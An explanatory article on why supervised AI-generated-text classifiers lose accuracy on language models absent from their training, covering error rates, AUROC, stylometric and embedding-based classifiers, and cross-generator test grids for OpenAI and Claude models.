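# Why AI-text classifiers fail on language models they were not trained on

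## What is a supervised AI-text classifier, and how is it tested on an unfamiliar model?

AI-text detection means judging from the finished text alone whether a person or a language model wrote it. Teachers run detectors on essays, conference organisers on papers and peer reviews, and researchers on samples of the web. Many of these detectors are supervised classifiers, programs that learn the difference from examples labelled "human" or "AI". They usually do very well on text from the models used to generate their training examples, but often much worse on text from other models. New models appear every few months, and the person running a detector seldom knows which model a writer used.

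### From labelled texts to a score

Researchers call the language model that wrote a text, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, its generator. Even a single model's output varies with the version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any later revision (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*).

To train a classifier, developers first need texts that they can be sure people wrote, which often means old ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used conference reviews from 2017 and earlier. The developers then have one or more generators write texts of the same kind. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) started with 12,000 human texts (abstracts, product reviews, news articles and answers to questions) and had seven generators write a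 counterpart to each one under six different prompts, which gave 504,000 AI texts. It also removed giveaways such as an opening "Certainly!", bullet points and unfilled placeholders, because a classifier could rely on those without learning anything about style.

Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Depending on its design, the classifier uses measured properties of the writing, such as sentence length, or a neural network's numerical representation of the text. Once trained, it gives an unlabelled text a score, often between 0 and 1, where higher means more like the AI examples. Schnell explains that a score of 0.98 does not necessarily mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. A true probability would also depend on how common AI texts are where the detector is used.

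A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It scores a text by how probable its words are under a language model, assuming that machine text is more predictable than human text. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related models, is a leading example. Watermarking requires the cooperation of the generator's owner, who uses a secret key to steer random choices between equally good words and can later check a text for the resulting pattern. Anthropic announced such a watermark for its Claude models in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models that carry it. A missing watermark does not prove that a human wrote the text.

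### Threshold, error rates and AUROC

To turn scores into verdicts, someone picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts it flags among those it should let through. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

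The FPR also depends on whether the texts are purely human-written or AI-polished. An AI-polished text is one that a person wrote and a language model then edited to improve the wording, without being asked to change the content. Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews this way, so flagging a polished review there is also an error. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled none of their human-written reviews as AI but 3.1% of the polished ones in their harder test set.

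Testers can set the threshold from human text alone. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, scores a large pool of human documents and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share, say 0.1%, scores above it. At commonly used thresholds, by contrast, the neural classifiers tested in *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark of detectors, frequently had an FPR over 10% on human-written text and never had one under 1%. A calibrated classifier can still exceed its target FPR on new text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, a simple classifier calibrated to a 1% FPR flagged 2.2% of new human passages.

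Many papers prefer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few AI texts at a low FPR. Suppose that 5% of human texts score above every AI text and the other 95% score below every AI text. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that allows only a 1% FPR has to sit among those top-scoring human texts, above all the AI ones, so the TPR is zero. David found a similar result for Binoculars on academic text from GPT-4.1, where the AUROC was 0.93 but the detector caught practically none of the text at a 1% FPR.

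### A new generator, a new domain, a new prompt

A held-out generator is one whose texts the developers kept out of training and used only for testing. The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's performance on the generators used in training and its performance on held-out ones. If the true positive rate (TPR) is 95% on the training generators and 20% on the held-out ones at the same threshold, the gap is 75 percentage points.

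The generator, the domain (the kind of text) and the prompt can all change between a classifier's training and its use. A classifier trained on news may be used on peer reviews, for example. Even with the same model, a student who asks for an essay "in the style of the example below" gets different prose from one who supplies only a title.

These changes affect a classifier's results differently. Swapping the generator leaves the human texts as they were, so for a given classifier and threshold the FPR on human-written text cannot change. The swap can instead lower the TPR, and it can raise the FPR on AI-polished text if the unfamiliar model did the polishing. A new prompt also changes only text that a model has written or reworded. A new domain replaces the human texts too, so it can sharply raise the FPR on them. In *MAGE* (2023), an early large test of detectors, even the best detector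 misclassified about 62% of human texts from domains absent from its training.

Xia and colleagues therefore vary one factor at a time. To test the effect of the generator, they keep the dataset and prompt type fixed, train on one model's texts and test on another's. To test the effect of domain, they keep the model and prompt type fixed and change the dataset. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, also fixes the generator when it measures the effect of domain. Many evaluations don't isolate the factors this way. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) evaluates detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers on a benchmark with five domains and eight families of generators. This resembles real use fairly well, but nobody can attribute a drop in the overall score to the generators alone.

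### Two ways to test on an unfamiliar generator

The simplest design is to train a classifier on text from one generator and test it on text from each of the others. Repeating this for every generator produces a square grid of results. The diagonal shows how well each classifier detects the generator it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it detects each generator it was not trained on. David did this for four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, and separately for four Claude models, reporting the TPR at a 1% FPR, averaged over ten training runs, in each cell. A grid shows which models write similarly enough for a classifier trained on one to detect another, and whether classifiers transfer as well from older models to newer ones as in the other direction. The test is harder than normal use, though, because a developer with texts from several generators would be unlikely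 to train on only one.

In the other standard design, leave-one-generator-out, researchers train the classifier on text from all but one of a pool of generators and test it on text from the one left out. They repeat this until each generator has been left out once. Saha and colleagues do this with five models. This design is closer to the situation of a developer who has trained on everything available when a new model comes out.

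The difficulty of the test depends on which models remain in the training pool. When Saha and colleagues hold out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the classifier still trains on reviews from Gemma 3, which also comes from Google. If models from the same developer write alike, the held-out model is less unfamiliar than it seems. *MAGE* uses a stricter test that sorts 27 generators into seven groups by origin and holds out a whole group at a time. Neither test reproduces the order in which models are released, because the training pool may include models newer than the one held out, while a detector in use always faces models released after it was trained.

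Both designs also require the tester to set the threshold without using labelled texts from the held-out generator, since a real user would not have them. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* does this by choosing one threshold on validation data from the training source and keeping it for every later test.

### What a flag is worth

Neither the TPR nor the FPR alone shows how likely a flag is to be right. A classifier with a 1% FPR that checks 900 human-written texts and 100 AI texts will wrongly flag about 9 of the human texts. If the AI texts come from a familiar generator and the TPR is 95%, it will also flag 95 of them, so about 91% of its 104 flags will be right.

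Now suppose the 100 AI texts come from a generator on which the classifier has a TPR of only 20%. It correctly flags 20 of them and misses the other 80. The 9 false flags remain, so about 69% of flags are right and nearly one in three is false. This also harms people whose texts are flagged, since a flag is now less reliable even though the classifier treats human writing exactly as before. Testing on human texts alone would not reveal the problem, because the FPR is still 1%.

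In general,

share of flags that are right = (a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR),

where *a* is the share of AI texts in the whole collection. That share matters as much as the classifier does. Schnell works through a detector with a 95% TPR and a 5% FPR: where half of all essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are right, and where 1% are, only about 16%.

### How many texts a test needs

The calculation above took the 1% FPR as known, but testers have to estimate it, and estimating a low rate requires a large sample. Suppose a classifier flags none of *n* human-written texts. If its true FPR is *p* and the texts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the FPR is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For all but small samples, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.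 Medical statisticians face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for the limit.

Finding no false flags in 100 human texts is therefore compatible with a true FPR of 3%. To support a claim of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts with no false flags, or about 4,700 with one. Saha and colleagues have 3,499 human-written reviews, which would be just enough if all of them were used for testing, but a supervised classifier needs some of them for training.

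Some collections of human text are larger. David has millions of human documents for calibrating thresholds and checking the FPR, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from before 2022, on which every flag counts as an error. But the FPR can change with the domain, so results on web pages are weak evidence about peer reviews. People's writing may also have changed since the older texts were written, partly through contact with AI tools.

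The TPR on a held-out generator has a margin of error too. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 texts, the true rate could easily be 84% or 95%. A difference of a few points between two generators in a test of that size may therefore be due to chance.

Even small false positive rates matter because institutions would use these tools on so many texts. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% can mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and 3% can mean 2,250. Pangram's documentation gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000 on fully human-written text, which would mean seven or eight. Confirming that rate for peer reviews would require testing about 30,000 human-written reviews without a single false flag.

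## How do stylometric and dense-embedding classifiers reach a decision?

Every supervised classifier turns a text into a list of numbers and then combines them into a score. In a stylometric classifier, each number measures a property of the writing that the developers chose in advance, such as average sentence length or the share of words that are verbs. In a dense-embedding classifier, a neural network produces hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual one.

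### Measuring style

Lists of stylometric features vary widely in length. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 features. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, extracted several thousand by counting short sequences of grammatical labels and similar annotations. Saha and colleagues drew up a list of 38 for peer reviews, divided into six groups.

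| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | 6 | Type-token ratio, root type-token ratio, Maas measure, share of words that occur only once, shares of distinct word pairs and word triples |
| Parts of speech | 13 | Shares of abstract nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, conjunctions and first- and second-person pronouns; how many of the abstract nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are rare; adjectives with endings such as "-ive" or "-ous" |
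| Sentences and syntax | 5 | Average sentence length; shares of questions, exclamations and sentences with a subordinating conjunction such as "because"; number of different part-of-speech labels |
| Readability | 4 | Syllables per word, share of words with three or more syllables, Flesch Reading Ease, Gunning Fog index |
| Emotion and sentiment | 7 | Shares of emotion words (all, positive, negative, other) and three scores for the tone or subjectivity of the text |
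| Surface | 3 | Average word length, shares of punctuation and of very common words such as "the" |

Software computes all of these, often approximately. It estimates syllables from where a hyphenation program would allow a line break. It finds emotion words by comparing each word's vector with the vectors of seed words such as "joy" and "anger". A word's vector is a list of 100 numbers based on the contexts in which the word usually appears. The software counts a verb as rare if it is not among the 5,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s, so some verbs common in machine learning probably count as rare.

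The measures of lexical variety need only two counts. If a text has *w* words, of which *t* are distinct, then

type-token ratio = t / w

root type-token ratio = t / √w

Maas measure = (ln w − ln t) / (ln w)²

A 200-word text with 120 distinct words has a type-token ratio of 120/200 = 0.60 and a root type-token ratio of 120/14.14 = 8.49. Its Maas measure is (5.298 − 4.787)/28.07, or about 0.018. A more varied vocabulary raises both ratios and lowers the Maas measure.

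Several formulas exist because the simple type-token ratio depends on text length. Writers keep reusing words like "the" and "model", so the ratio falls as a text gets longer. If the same text continues to 400 words, 200 of them distinct, the ratio drops to 0.50 and the root version rises to 10, while the Maas measure moves only from 0.018 to 0.019.

Language models often write longer answers than people do, so a classifier can pick up on length instead of style. Leaving word count out of the features doesn't fully prevent this. Saha and colleagues' 38 features do not include it, but dividing the root type-token ratio by the plain one and squaring the result recovers it: (8.49/0.60)² ≈ 200. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) addressed the problem by pairing each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count.

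The readability formulas combine sentence length with word length:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Gunning Fog index = 0.4 × (words / sentences + 100 × complex words / words)

Complex words here are those with at least three syllables. If the 200-word text has 10 sentences, 320 syllables and 30 complex words, its Flesch score is about 51, where higher means easier to read, and its Fog index is 14, meaning a reader needs roughly 14 years of schooling to understand it. Both formulas reuse quantities already on the list, so the 38 features provide considerably fewer than 38 independent pieces of information.

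Some feature lists include more than style in the ordinary sense. Baidya and colleagues use more than 60 features, including the frequency of stock phrases such as "it is worth noting". They also use GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how predictable each sentence is and how much predictability varies within a text. Their classifier therefore includes the main signal of a zero-shot detector among its features.

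### Combining the features

Shan and colleagues combine their features by logistic regression, the simplest method in common use. Each feature gets a weight, and the classifier adds up the weighted values and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the feature values and the β's are the weights learned in training. A given rise in lexical variety always adds the same amount to the sum, whatever the other features are, so logistic regression on these features cannot express a rule such as "varied vocabulary is suspicious only if the sentences are also long".

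A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the type-token ratio above 0.55?" followed by "is the average sentence longer than 22 words?", and each path ends in a leaf that holds a score. One tree is usually too crude, so boosting adds up the scores of many. Saha et al. and Baidya et al. both use XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that Chen and Guestrin introduced in *XGBoost* (2016). Finding the best set of trees all at once is intractable, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, so the program adds one tree at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

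A small example shows how it chooses a test. Take 80 training texts, 40 human and 40 AI, and let every text start with a probability of 0.5 of being AI. For each text the program computes g = p − y, where *p* is the current probability and *y* is 1 for AI and 0 for human, and h = p(1 − p). Suppose that 30 AI texts and 10 human ones have a type-token ratio above 0.55, and the other 10 AI texts and 30 human ones fall below. Write G and H for the sums of g and h within a leaf. Above the cut, G = 30 × (−0.5) + 10 × 0.5 = −10 and H = 40 × 0.25 = 10. Below it, G = 10 and H = 10. The best score for a leaf is

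leaf score = −G / (H + λ),

where λ is a penalty that keeps scores small. With λ = 1, the upper leaf gets 10/11 = 0.91 and the lower one −0.91. The value of the split is

gain = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ,

where L and R stand for the two leaves and γ is a charge for the extra leaf. Here the gain is about 9.1 − γ. A feature that left 20 human and 20 AI texts on each side would gain nothing. The program compares the possible cuts on the available features, takes the one with the largest gain, and repeats the process inside each branch.

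It then adds only a fraction of the new tree's scores. At Baidya and colleagues' learning rate of 0.05, the upper leaf contributes 0.045 instead of 0.91, which raises the probability for its texts from 50% to about 51%. The texts that the classifier still gets wrong have the largest errors, so they influence the next tree most. After 400 trees, each up to six tests deep, these small steps move the probability for most texts far from 50%.

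### From tokens to a summary vector

A dense-embedding classifier first splits the text into tokens. A token is usually a whole word if the word is common, or a piece of one if it is rare. An encoder, which is a neural network that reads the whole passage, then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Saha and colleagues use the encoder RoBERTa, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

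The standard version, RoBERTa-base, has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, so "sound" gets different vectors in "technically sound" and "the sound of rain". The network learned to do this before anyone used it for detection, when Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) trained it to fill in hidden words in over 160 gigabytes of English text. DeBERTa-v3, another popular encoder, keeps separate vectors for a token's content and its position, and its developers trained it to spot tokens that another network had swapped in.

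The classifier still needs one vector for the whole passage. Developers usually put a special marker in front of the text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector takes in information from all the other tokens, and after the last layer its 768 numbers summarize the passage. Some developers average the vectors of all the tokens instead.

A classification head then turns the summary into a decision. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple head, a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the 768 numbers for "human" and another for "AI", then converts the two sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Saha and colleagues' head has five labels: human-written, AI-polished, and three kinds of AI-generated review that differ in how much the reviewer put into the prompt. A review counts as flagged if it gets any of the three AI-generated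 labels.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, write for the two-label case as

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

with *y* and *p* as before. For an AI text, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being AI, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. With five labels, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct one. For each batch of texts, the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces it.

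### Full fine-tuning or a frozen encoder

In full fine-tuning, training adjusts every layer of the encoder as well as the head, so the network's representation of text changes to suit the task. Shen and colleagues found that, when the training and test texts came from the same benchmark, this simple method matched or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with.

The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its output. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) runs each text through an unmodified encoder such as RoBERTa, averages the last layer's vectors into 768 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. Training adjusts only the regression's 768 weights and a constant, so the classifier can still adapt to the training generators even though the encoder can't.

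In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found that on held-out generators, a classifier on frozen embeddings trained with about 25 labelled texts per class reached an AUROC of 0.893, against 0.831 for an encoder fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. But the two had different training data. When both had the same data, full fine-tuning did better on four of five network designs, so freezing is not a general solution.

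Smirnov's other experiment split the fine-tuned detector's signal into a part already present in the original encoder and a part that fine-tuning added. On text from unfamiliar generators, the inherited part had an AUROC of roughly 0.72 to 0.86, while the added part reached only 0.55 to 0.60, not far above chance. Smirnov interprets the inherited part as a measure of how typical, or predictable, the prose is. That would explain why these detectors often flag polished, formal human writing.

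### Texts that are too long for the encoder

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 words of ordinary English), and many developers cut longer texts off at that limit. This can reduce performance surprisingly little. On the *MAGE* benchmark, Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa had an average recall (the mean of its success rates on human and AI texts) of 89.2% with 512 tokens, compared with 90.5% for a detector that accepts 4,096.

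Saha and colleagues instead train on overlapping segments of fixed length. At test time, the classifier labels each segment separately, and the review gets the most common label. For example, with invented sizes, a review of 1,200 tokens gives five segments of 400 tokens if a new one starts every 200. If the classifier labels three of them AI-generated, it flags the whole review. Because the segments overlap, a passage at the edge of one also appears in the middle of another.

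Voting helps most when segments fail independently. If each of five segments independently had a 10% chance of a wrong label, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But real segments share an author, a topic and, where they overlap, many of the same words. Saha and colleagues make a similar point about running detectors on whole papers, where one author's style could cause the same error in many windows. An unfamiliar generator poses the same problem, because a habit that makes one segment look human probably appears in all of them. Majority voting also hides short AI passages in a mostly human text, because the human segments outvote them.

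A stylometric classifier has no such limit and can measure a text of any length without splitting it. But very short texts give noisy values, and some features, such as the type-token ratio, change with text length.

### What each classifier can use, and what people can check

The 38 stylometric features discard nearly everything about which words a text contains and in what order. If a language model overuses one verb, the features reflect this only indirectly, such as through a slightly higher share of verbs. A developer who wants the classifier to detect a phrase has to add a feature for it. An encoder receives the words in sequence, so it can pick up favourite phrases, the order of arguments and habits that no developer thought of. It can also pick up the topic and any formatting that the developers forgot to remove.

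This extra information doesn't always improve accuracy on familiar text. On HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions, Baidya and colleagues' boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.9996 and their fine-tuned RoBERTa had 0.9994. Saha and colleagues' two classifiers also both do well on peer reviews from the generators whose text they were trained on.

Stylometry's clearer advantage is that people can inspect it. An editor can look up a review's feature values and see which ones pushed the score up. Baidya and colleagues call their boosted trees "fully interpretable", which seems too strong for 400 trees with up to 64 leaves each. Nobody can follow as many as 25,600 leaf scores, so researchers summarise how much each feature matters overall.

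Which features appear important depends on how researchers measure importance. Shan and colleagues used both the size of a feature's weight and the drop in accuracy when they shuffled its values in the training data and retrained. Several features had large weights but little effect on accuracy. They ran the shuffling test on all their data together, on each of five domains and on each of eight generators, for a total of 14 conditions. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 conditions, and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use over different words, was in 12. AI texts scored higher on both. Burstiness, which measures how unevenly word frequencies are spread, ranked third on the pooled data but was not consistently important in the separate conditions. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites a survey that found that no single feature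 reliably identifies the author and that importance shifts between generators and datasets. This is compatible with Shan and colleagues' results, because a feature can be useful in nearly every condition without being reliable on its own.

The 768 numbers in a summary vector are unlabeled, so researchers can only probe them indirectly. For example, they can change a text and see how the score changes, or search for a direction among the vectors that matches a known property, as Smirnov did with predictability.

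The classifiers also differ in how much freedom they have to fit the training generators:

| Classifier | Numbers that training can adjust |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 14 features | 15 |
| Logistic regression on 768 frozen numbers | 769 |
| 400 boosted trees, six tests deep | Up to 25,600 leaf scores, plus the choice of up to 25,200 tests |
| Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base | About 125 million |

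Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36,968 texts from HC3, so the model had over 3,000 parameters per training text. A network of that size can easily store the quirks of a single generator. Small classifiers can also rely on such quirks, because one weight on one feature is enough to exploit a quirk that only one generator has.

Neither training objective discourages reliance on features peculiar to one generator. Suppose the training data hold 100 human texts, 50 texts from generator A and 50 from generator B. One feature picks out half of A's texts and half of B's, and a second picks out all of A's and none of B's. Neither picks out any human text. A split on either feature puts 50 AI texts in one leaf and leaves 50 AI and 100 human texts in the other, so G, H and the gain are identical, and XGBoost's objective does not favor the feature that the generators share. If a held-out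 generator C has the shared habit as often as A and B do, but lacks A's peculiarity, the first feature picks out half of its texts and the second picks out none.

The same holds for cross-entropy, which depends only on the human or AI label and the probability that the classifier assigns. Developers usually know which generator wrote each training text and could add a term that rewards consistency across generators, but the standard loss does not use that information.

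## How much accuracy is lost when the generator changes?

Depending on the two models involved, a detector can lose almost none or most of its ability to catch AI text. In tests by David, with 1% of human text wrongly flagged, detectors caught an average of 94% of the text from the model they were trained on and 70% of the text from other models by the same company. The lowest rate was 22%. Baidya and colleagues found that a similar detector lost very little on five unfamiliar models, and concluded that a change of domain does more harm. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured performance differently and used different models.

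### A short history, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in several sizes in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the release, reports a detector with about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version. Detectors trained on text from a larger version worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on text from a smaller version worked less well on text from larger ones.

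*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors on text from generators with a different architecture from the one they were trained on. The detectors read passages of 160 tokens, of which a model had written at most 40. A detector trained on text from a convolutional network was 92.9% accurate on that network's text and 81.2% accurate on text from a transformer (the design behind most current language models). Another detector, trained on the transformer's text, was 87.9% accurate on the transformer's text and 86.5% accurate on the convolutional network's.

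When both detectors are tested on the same text, neither generator's text was clearly better to train on. On transformer text, the detector trained on the convolutional network's text was 6.7 points behind the one trained on transformer text. On convolutional text, the detector trained on transformer text was 6.4 points behind. The detector trained on transformer text lost only 1.4 points when the generator changed, but the convolutional network's text was also easier to detect, so the small loss doesn't show that transformer text is better training data.

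Changing the corpus reduced accuracy far more than changing the generator's architecture. A detector trained on fiction was 91.7% accurate on fiction, 63.5% on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that detectors work well on a new architecture but are more sensitive to the generator's training data. This was an early form of the dispute over whether domain or generator matters more. The experiment didn't separate the two cleanly, because the researchers trained a new generator on each corpus, so the human writing and the model changed together.

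By 2023 there were many more generators to compare. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used 13, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. (The detectors are supervised; "zero-shot" in the title means that they had no training on the new generator.) For a detector trained on generator M and tested on generator N, they defined the loss as

Acc-Gap = (accuracy on N of a detector trained on N) − (accuracy on N of a detector trained on M).

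On news, a detector trained on GPT-3 scored 3.6 points lower on GPT-4's text than a detector trained on GPT-4 did, while the GPT-4 detector scored 5.5 points lower on GPT-3's text than the GPT-3 detector did. Comparing detectors on the same text allows for some generators being easier to detect than others. In three other pairs of a medium and a large model, the detector trained on the larger model also lost more, the opposite of what OpenAI had found with GPT-2. Most of these differences are only a few points, on about 1,000 test texts per generator, so this pattern is less certain than the finding that detectors transfer well between closely related models.

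Pu and colleagues found that no single detector worked on all 13 generators, and that detectors transferred especially poorly between GPT-3 or GPT-4 and the rest. A detector trained on every generator except those two had an accuracy of 42.7% on a news test set split evenly between human and GPT-4 text, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It must have flagged the human texts as AI-written more often than GPT-4's, by about 15 percentage points. On film reviews its accuracy was 62.8%. But when GPT-3 stayed in the training set and only GPT-4 and one LLaMA model were left out, accuracy on GPT-4's news text was 84.6%. A detector can do well on a new model if its training set includes a closely related one.

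*MAGE* showed that a new generator and a new domain cause different errors. These are the results for its best detector, which uses an encoder called Longformer:

| Test texts | TPR | FPR on human-written text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators and domains | 98.3% | 17.2% | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar group of generators | 89.9% | 16.7% | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar domain | 98.8% | 62.0% | 0.93 |

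The detector missed more AI text when the generator was unfamiliar, and it wrongly flagged most human text when the domain was unfamiliar. A newer encoder made little difference. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), a detector based on ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.943 on GPT-4 text from four new domains, compared with Longformer's 0.94.

*RAID* tested existing detectors on text from several families of generators. Following Sarvazyan and colleagues (2023), it used the largest model from each family, and it set each detector's threshold so that 5% of human text was wrongly flagged. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 caught 96% of GPT-2's text, 54% of ChatGPT's and 34% of GPT-4's.

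Another RoBERTa detector, trained on ChatGPT's text, caught 66% of text from ChatGPT and 70% from each of the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. It caught only 30% of text from GPT-4 and 18% from Mistral's base version, which had not been trained for dialogue. For this detector, chat training seems to have mattered more than which company built the model. But these detectors were also tested on new domains and prompts, which probably explains why this one missed a third of the text even from ChatGPT.

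Sampling settings, which control how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities, can also make a familiar generator hard to detect. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a detector trained on other models was 93% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 when words were sampled only from the most probable ones, and 66% accurate when they were sampled from all of them. In *RAID*, a penalty on repeated words lowered the detection rate by up to 38 points. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that RoBERTa detectors trained on text generated with such a penalty or with high randomness often fail on text generated with other settings, and that detectors trained on other settings often fail on these. Training on a mixture of settings gave an average accuracy of 94%. A test that changes the generator and the sampling settings together can therefore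 overstate the effect of the generator.

### Training on one model, testing on another

David's grids cover more recent models. The OpenAI models date from March 2023 (GPT-3.5) to April 2025 (GPT-4.1 and o4-mini), and the Claude models from March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to May 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet). Each detector is a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. The texts are academic writing and stories, plus news for the OpenAI models only. The figures are TPRs at a 1% FPR on human text, and each row shows one training model.

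| Detector trained on | Text from GPT-3.5 | Text from GPT-4o | Text from GPT-4.1 | Text from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

| Detector trained on | Text from Claude 3 Opus | Text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text from Claude 4 Sonnet |
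|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

Classifiers average 97% accuracy on the model they were trained on in the OpenAI family and 90% in the Claude family. On other models, the average is 70% in both families, a mean loss of 27 points for OpenAI and 20 for Claude.

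Individual pairs differ widely from these averages. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 catches 92% of GPT-4o's text, but only 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. A school that bought this detector in 2023 and tested it on GPT-4o a year later would have had little reason to expect the later drops. Among the three Claude Sonnet models, every detector catches at least 79%. Most of the loss in the Claude family comes from pairs that include Claude 3 Opus, which average 55%.

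Some detectors catch at least as much of another model's text as the detector trained on that model does. The detector trained on o4-mini catches 96% of GPT-4.1's text, the same share as the detector trained on GPT-4.1. The detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet catches 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text, while the one trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet catches 89%.

The grids have some weaknesses. David had about 4,000 labelled texts per domain for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but 667 for GPT-4.1 and 800 each for o4-mini and the Claude models, so the rows differ in the amount of training data as well as its source. The detectors read at most 256 tokens at a time, and longer passages might be easier to classify. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, with no indication of how much the runs differed. In a separate comparison, the supervised detector caught 99–100% of Claude 3 Opus's text, compared with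 85% in the grid, so the Opus figures may depend heavily on the details of training.

### Are newer models better training data?

David concludes that training on newer models generally transfers better to older ones than the reverse. If so, developers could cover older generators by training on the latest one. In the most striking example, from the two models at the ends of the OpenAI table, a classifier trained on o4-mini has a true positive rate of 56% on GPT-3.5, while one trained on GPT-3.5 has a rate of 22% on o4-mini.

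Detectors trained on the newer model transfer better in four of the six OpenAI pairs, but three of those four involve o4-mini. The three pairs without it are nearly balanced. Detectors trained on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reach 92% and 89% on text from the other model. The figures are 81% and 80% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 57% and 65% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month, so the difference between them (96% against 75%) can't be due to age. The OpenAI table may show only that o4-mini's text is unusually good training data, or unusually hard for other detectors to recognise.

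The Claude table gives even less support. Claude 3 Opus is the oldest of the four models, yet training on it works better in all three of its pairs. A detector trained on Opus catches 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's text, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet catches 48% of Opus's. Among the three Sonnet models, training on the newer model in each pair works better, but only by two to four points.

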